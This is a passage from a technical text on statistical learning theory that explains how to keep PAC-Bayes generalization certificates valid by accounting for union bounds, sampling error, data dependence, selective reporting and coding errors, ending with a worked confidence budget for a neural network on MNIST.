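Catoni's bound with a fixed parameter C needs the same treatment. In the running example, the bound rises from 0.106 at the best C to about 0.120 at half or twice that value. A learner could fix ten values of C beforehand, each double the last. If the best C lay within their range, one of them would be within a factor of √2 of it, and the bound would be at most about 0.110, including the ln 10 added for choosing among the ten values.

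Lamb and colleagues use a newer version of Catoni's bound that holds for all values of λ at once, so it remains valid when λ is chosen by minimising it. The ln(1/δ) in the version for one fixed λ becomes ln( (2 + √(2n))/δ ), and at the best λ the bound equals the one obtained by inverting the binary kl. For 10,000 examples, the extra factor inside the logarithm is about 143. A fixed list of fewer than 143 values would have a smaller correction, and could give a tighter bound if one of them were close enough to the best λ.

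Their certificates for language-model judges also depend on other choices, each recorded in the description of the judge. Choosing between two levels of precision takes 1 bit, and choosing among five takes 3. One more bit records which of two encodings they used for the weights. Each bit adds 0.69 to the divergence.

A learner that reports the best of several bounds needs a correction only if the bounds can fail on different samples. The Pinsker, quadratic and refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bounds all follow from the kl theorem and hold whenever the kl bound does, so a learner may report the smallest of them without a correction. Bounds with separate proofs each need their own share of δ. Bazinet and colleagues add a bound on a surrogate's risk to a bound on its disagreement with the target network. Each bound fails with probability at most δ, so the sum holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

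That figure is valid only if the unlabelled examples played no part in choosing the surrogate. If they did, the disagreement bound has to hold for every possible surrogate, and the penalty for the surrogate's complexity is counted twice. Bazinet and colleagues trained surrogates in this way for two language models that classify Amazon reviews, using a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. The certificate was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, although both models had test losses of about 0.01.

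### Estimating the empirical risk by sampling

For a random neural network, the learner's estimate of the empirical risk comes from a finite number of draws and may be too low, so it needs a bound of its own. Langford and Caruana supplied one. If m independent draws have an average error of r, then with probability at least 1 − δ′,

kl( r ‖ R̂(Q) ) ≤ ln(2/δ′) / m.

The learner inverts this bound to get an upper limit on R̂(Q), then uses that limit in place of the empirical risk in the PAC-Bayes certificate. The substitution is valid because the certificate increases with the empirical risk. The resulting certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. Langford and Caruana gave each of the two bounds half of the total failure probability.

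Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks and set δ′ to 0.01. Each network classified all 55,000 training images, for a total of about 8 billion predictions. With these settings, an observed average of 0.05 becomes an upper limit of 0.052, and the certificate in the running example rises from 0.107 to 0.110. With 1,000 draws, the limit would be 0.076 and the certificate 0.141.

Most of this correction is avoidable. The formula allows for errors that vary as much as coin flips from one draw to the next, but each network's error is averaged over the whole training set, and these averages vary far less. Empirical Bernstein inequalities, which Seldin's textbook covers, use the variance observed in the sample. If the networks' error rates had a standard deviation of 0.01, about 10,000 draws would give the same precision as 150,000 do now.

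The parameter δ′ concerns only the learner's own random draws, so the learner can shrink this correction by making more draws, without collecting more data. But it may not repeat the estimation until it gets a low average. If it estimates the same posterior several times, it should pool the draws. If it compares 20 posteriors by their estimated certificates, it can use δ′/20 for each estimate or make fresh draws for the posterior it selects.

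A stated confidence level should account for the failure probability of the sampling as well as that of the PAC-Bayes theorem. García-Pérez and colleagues state a level of 0.975, which accounts only for the theorem.

### Computing the final number

The bound values computed during training are not guarantees, because they combine the loss on one mini-batch with the n of the whole sample. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of 60,000 training images. In one pass through them in batches of 250, at least one batch will usually have an error rate of 2% or less, and a learner who reported the lowest value seen in training would be reporting the value from that batch.

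The final calculation must use exactly the examples counted in n. It must also use the loss that the guarantee covers, not the surrogate. Bastian and colleagues fixed the order of their Rényi divergence at 1.5 in advance. Trying several orders would have required a union bound, because the order is part of the formula.

If the loss can exceed 1, the learner divides it by its largest possible value and later multiplies the certificate by that value, which also multiplies the penalty. Bazinet and colleagues certify a smoothed cross-entropy that can reach 9.21 for ten classes, so a penalty of 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1 adds about 0.09 to the certificate for the smoothed loss. Any smoothing or clipping has to be the same for every example, and the guarantee covers only the modified loss.

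The certificate no longer holds if the classifier changes after this calculation. Rounding the weights to 4 bits to save memory is such a change, so Lamb and colleagues round first and then certify the rounded classifier.

### Drawing a second time

A disintegrated bound applies only if the learner draws one classifier and keeps it. If the learner draws 20 classifiers at δ = 0.05 and keeps the one with the lowest certificate, the union bound limits the failure probability only to 20 × 0.05, which is 1.

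A learner who wants several draws can divide δ among them in advance, and the guarantee then holds for whichever classifier the learner keeps. In the example with three voters, about 9% of the drawn majority votes are bad. Allowing two draws raises the certificate of a good one by less than 0.0001, and the chance that both are bad is below 1%.

Extra draws can lower the typical certificate. In the running example, the log-ratio that replaces the divergence has a mean of 200. The smallest log-ratio among ten draws is about 169 on average, and the correction for ten draws is only 2.3. If the draws have the same empirical risk, the certificate falls from 0.107 to about 0.102.

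### The data that the guarantee describes

Lamb and colleagues explain what the i.i.d. assumption means for their judges. The distribution depends on the model whose outputs the judge labels, how that model generates text, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) and the mix of user prompts, all of which must stay the same after certification. The distribution may contain anything, including attempts to break the model's safety rules, as one of their benchmarks does.

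After the distribution changes, they recommend recomputing the certificate on a labelled sample from the new one. This can take fewer examples than the original certificate, because the ordinary held-out bound applies if the new examples were not used to train the judge. With 32 errors on 200 new examples, the exact binomial bound is about 0.21.

Sometimes a user knows a limit on how much the data have changed. If at most 10% of the new inputs come from an unfamiliar source and the rest follow the old distribution, a certificate of 0.107 still guarantees an error of at most 0.9 × 0.107 + 0.1, or about 0.196, even if the classifier gets every unfamiliar input wrong. Without such a limit, the old certificate provides no guarantee for the new data.

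Dependence within the sample is easier to overlook. If a dataset of 10,000 consists of 5,000 examples that each appear twice, then n is 5,000, and the certificate in the running example should be 0.138 instead of 0.107. Rotated or cropped copies of training images don't count as additional examples either. Several answers to the same prompt may also depend on one another.

The prior must be independent of the sample but can depend on the distribution. A pretrained judge may have learned from similar data, and Lamb and colleagues explain that this is why a very small adaptation is enough. However, it must not have learned from the certification sample. They write that they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the judges' training data, but this does not rule it out.

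A similar rule applies to prompts. A prompt that the user writes before seeing the sample adds no bits to the bound's complexity term. Choosing among 16 such prompts by their results on the sample adds 4 bits. A free-form prompt of 100 characters, revised until it works well on the sample, adds 800 bits if each character is stored in 8. On 792 examples with an error rate of 0.16, those 800 bits alone would give a certificate of about 0.73, which is worse than guessing.

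Public benchmarks create a milder form of the same problem. For years, researchers have chosen architectures, initialisations and learning rates by their results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so even a "data-free" prior is not strictly independent of these images. The effect is probably small. If this selection amounted to picking the best of a million configurations, the correction would be ln(10⁶) ≈ 13.8, and the certificate in the running example would rise from 0.107 to 0.109. Pretrained weights can carry much more information about the sample than the choice of architecture.

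### Which certificates readers see

The confidence parameter δ has to be fixed before the data arrive. Otherwise a learner could choose a δ that brings the certificate just below some target. This gains little when the divergence is large, since changing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 adds only 1.6 to a divergence of 200.

A more serious problem arises when many learners compute certificates and only the best ones are published. Readers then face the same selection problem as the learner who picked the best of a thousand coin-tossers.

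Suppose 20 teams each train a classifier with a risk of 0.10 and test it on their own 1,000 held-out examples, using a bound that fails 5% of the time. The probability that at least one of the 20 bounds is false is about 64%. Because all the classifiers have the same risk, the lowest bound is false whenever any of them is. If only the team with the lowest bound publishes, the published bound therefore has a 64% chance of being false, even though every team applied its bound correctly. Setting each bound's failure probability to 0.05/20 would reduce that chance to at most 5%. For a team that observed 100 errors, this would raise the kl form of the bound from 0.125 to 0.136.

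The same arithmetic applies within a single paper. Dziugaite and Roy report seven bounds that each hold with probability at least 0.965, so all seven hold together with probability at least 0.755. García-Pérez and colleagues repeat some experiments with ten random seeds and report results such as 0.325 ± 0.006. They warn that this range describes only how much the certificate varies between runs, not the confidence in the bound. Reading 0.331 as a safe upper limit on the risk would therefore be a mistake.

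### Errors in the code

Nobody can observe the true risk, so a programming error can make a certificate false without any visible sign. For example, a program might average the divergence over the weights instead of summing it. For Dziugaite and Roy's network with 471,000 weights, this would reduce the divergence from 5,144 to 0.011 and the certificate from 0.161 to about 0.033. The random network's test error was 0.034, so the false certificate would look almost perfectly tight.

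Training on random labels would expose the mistake, because the network that Dziugaite and Roy trained this way would get a certificate of about 0.12 although it is wrong half the time on new images. The divergence must also be zero when the posterior equals the prior, and 0.5 when the mean of a single Gaussian weight moves by one standard deviation. A certificate far below the error on a large, untouched test set points to a mistake in the procedure, but a certificate above the test error does not prove that the code is right.

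### A complete confidence budget

The certificate for the same 471,000-weight network can be worked out from start to finish. Suppose a learner trains all six of the architectures that Dziugaite and Roy trained on true labels and will report only the one with the lowest certificate. It proceeds as follows:

1. Before training, set the total failure probability to 0.035, with 0.025 for the PAC-Bayes theorem and 0.01 for sampling. Divide the 0.025 equally among the six architectures, then divide each share over the list of prior variances.
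2. Draw random initial weights for each architecture and centre its prior on them.
3. Train each network in any way, and round its prior variance to a value on the list.
4. Estimate the six certificates and choose the lowest, which belongs to the network with one hidden layer of 600 units. Suppose its variance ends near its starting value, at j = 370.
5. Draw 150,000 fresh networks from the chosen posterior and compute their average error on all 55,000 images. If this average is 0.0266, the upper limit on the empirical risk is 0.028.
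6. Add up the terms in the numerator of the bound.

Dziugaite and Roy's version of the theorem has ln(n/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ), and it divides by n − 1. The terms are:

| Term | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the prior | KL(Q‖P) | 5,144 |
| Confidence and sample size | ln(55,000/0.025) | 14.6 |
| Choice of the prior variance | 2·ln 370 + ln(π²/6) | 12.3 |
| Choice among six architectures | ln 6 | 1.8 |
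| Total | | 5,172.7 |

Dividing the total by 54,999 gives K = 0.0941. Inverting the binary kl at an empirical risk of 0.028 gives a bound of 0.161. Dziugaite and Roy leave out the term for the architectures and report the same figure, because the term is too small to change the third decimal place. With probability at least 0.965 over the 55,000 images and the 150,000 draws, the random network misclassifies at most 16.1% of new images from the same distribution.

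Accounting for the choices of variance and architecture raises this certificate by less than 0.0003 in total, and the correction for sampling raises it by about 0.003. Without the divergence, the certificate would be 0.034. Reducing the total failure probability from 0.035 to one in a million, split equally between the theorem and the sampling, would raise the certificate only from 0.161 to 0.163.
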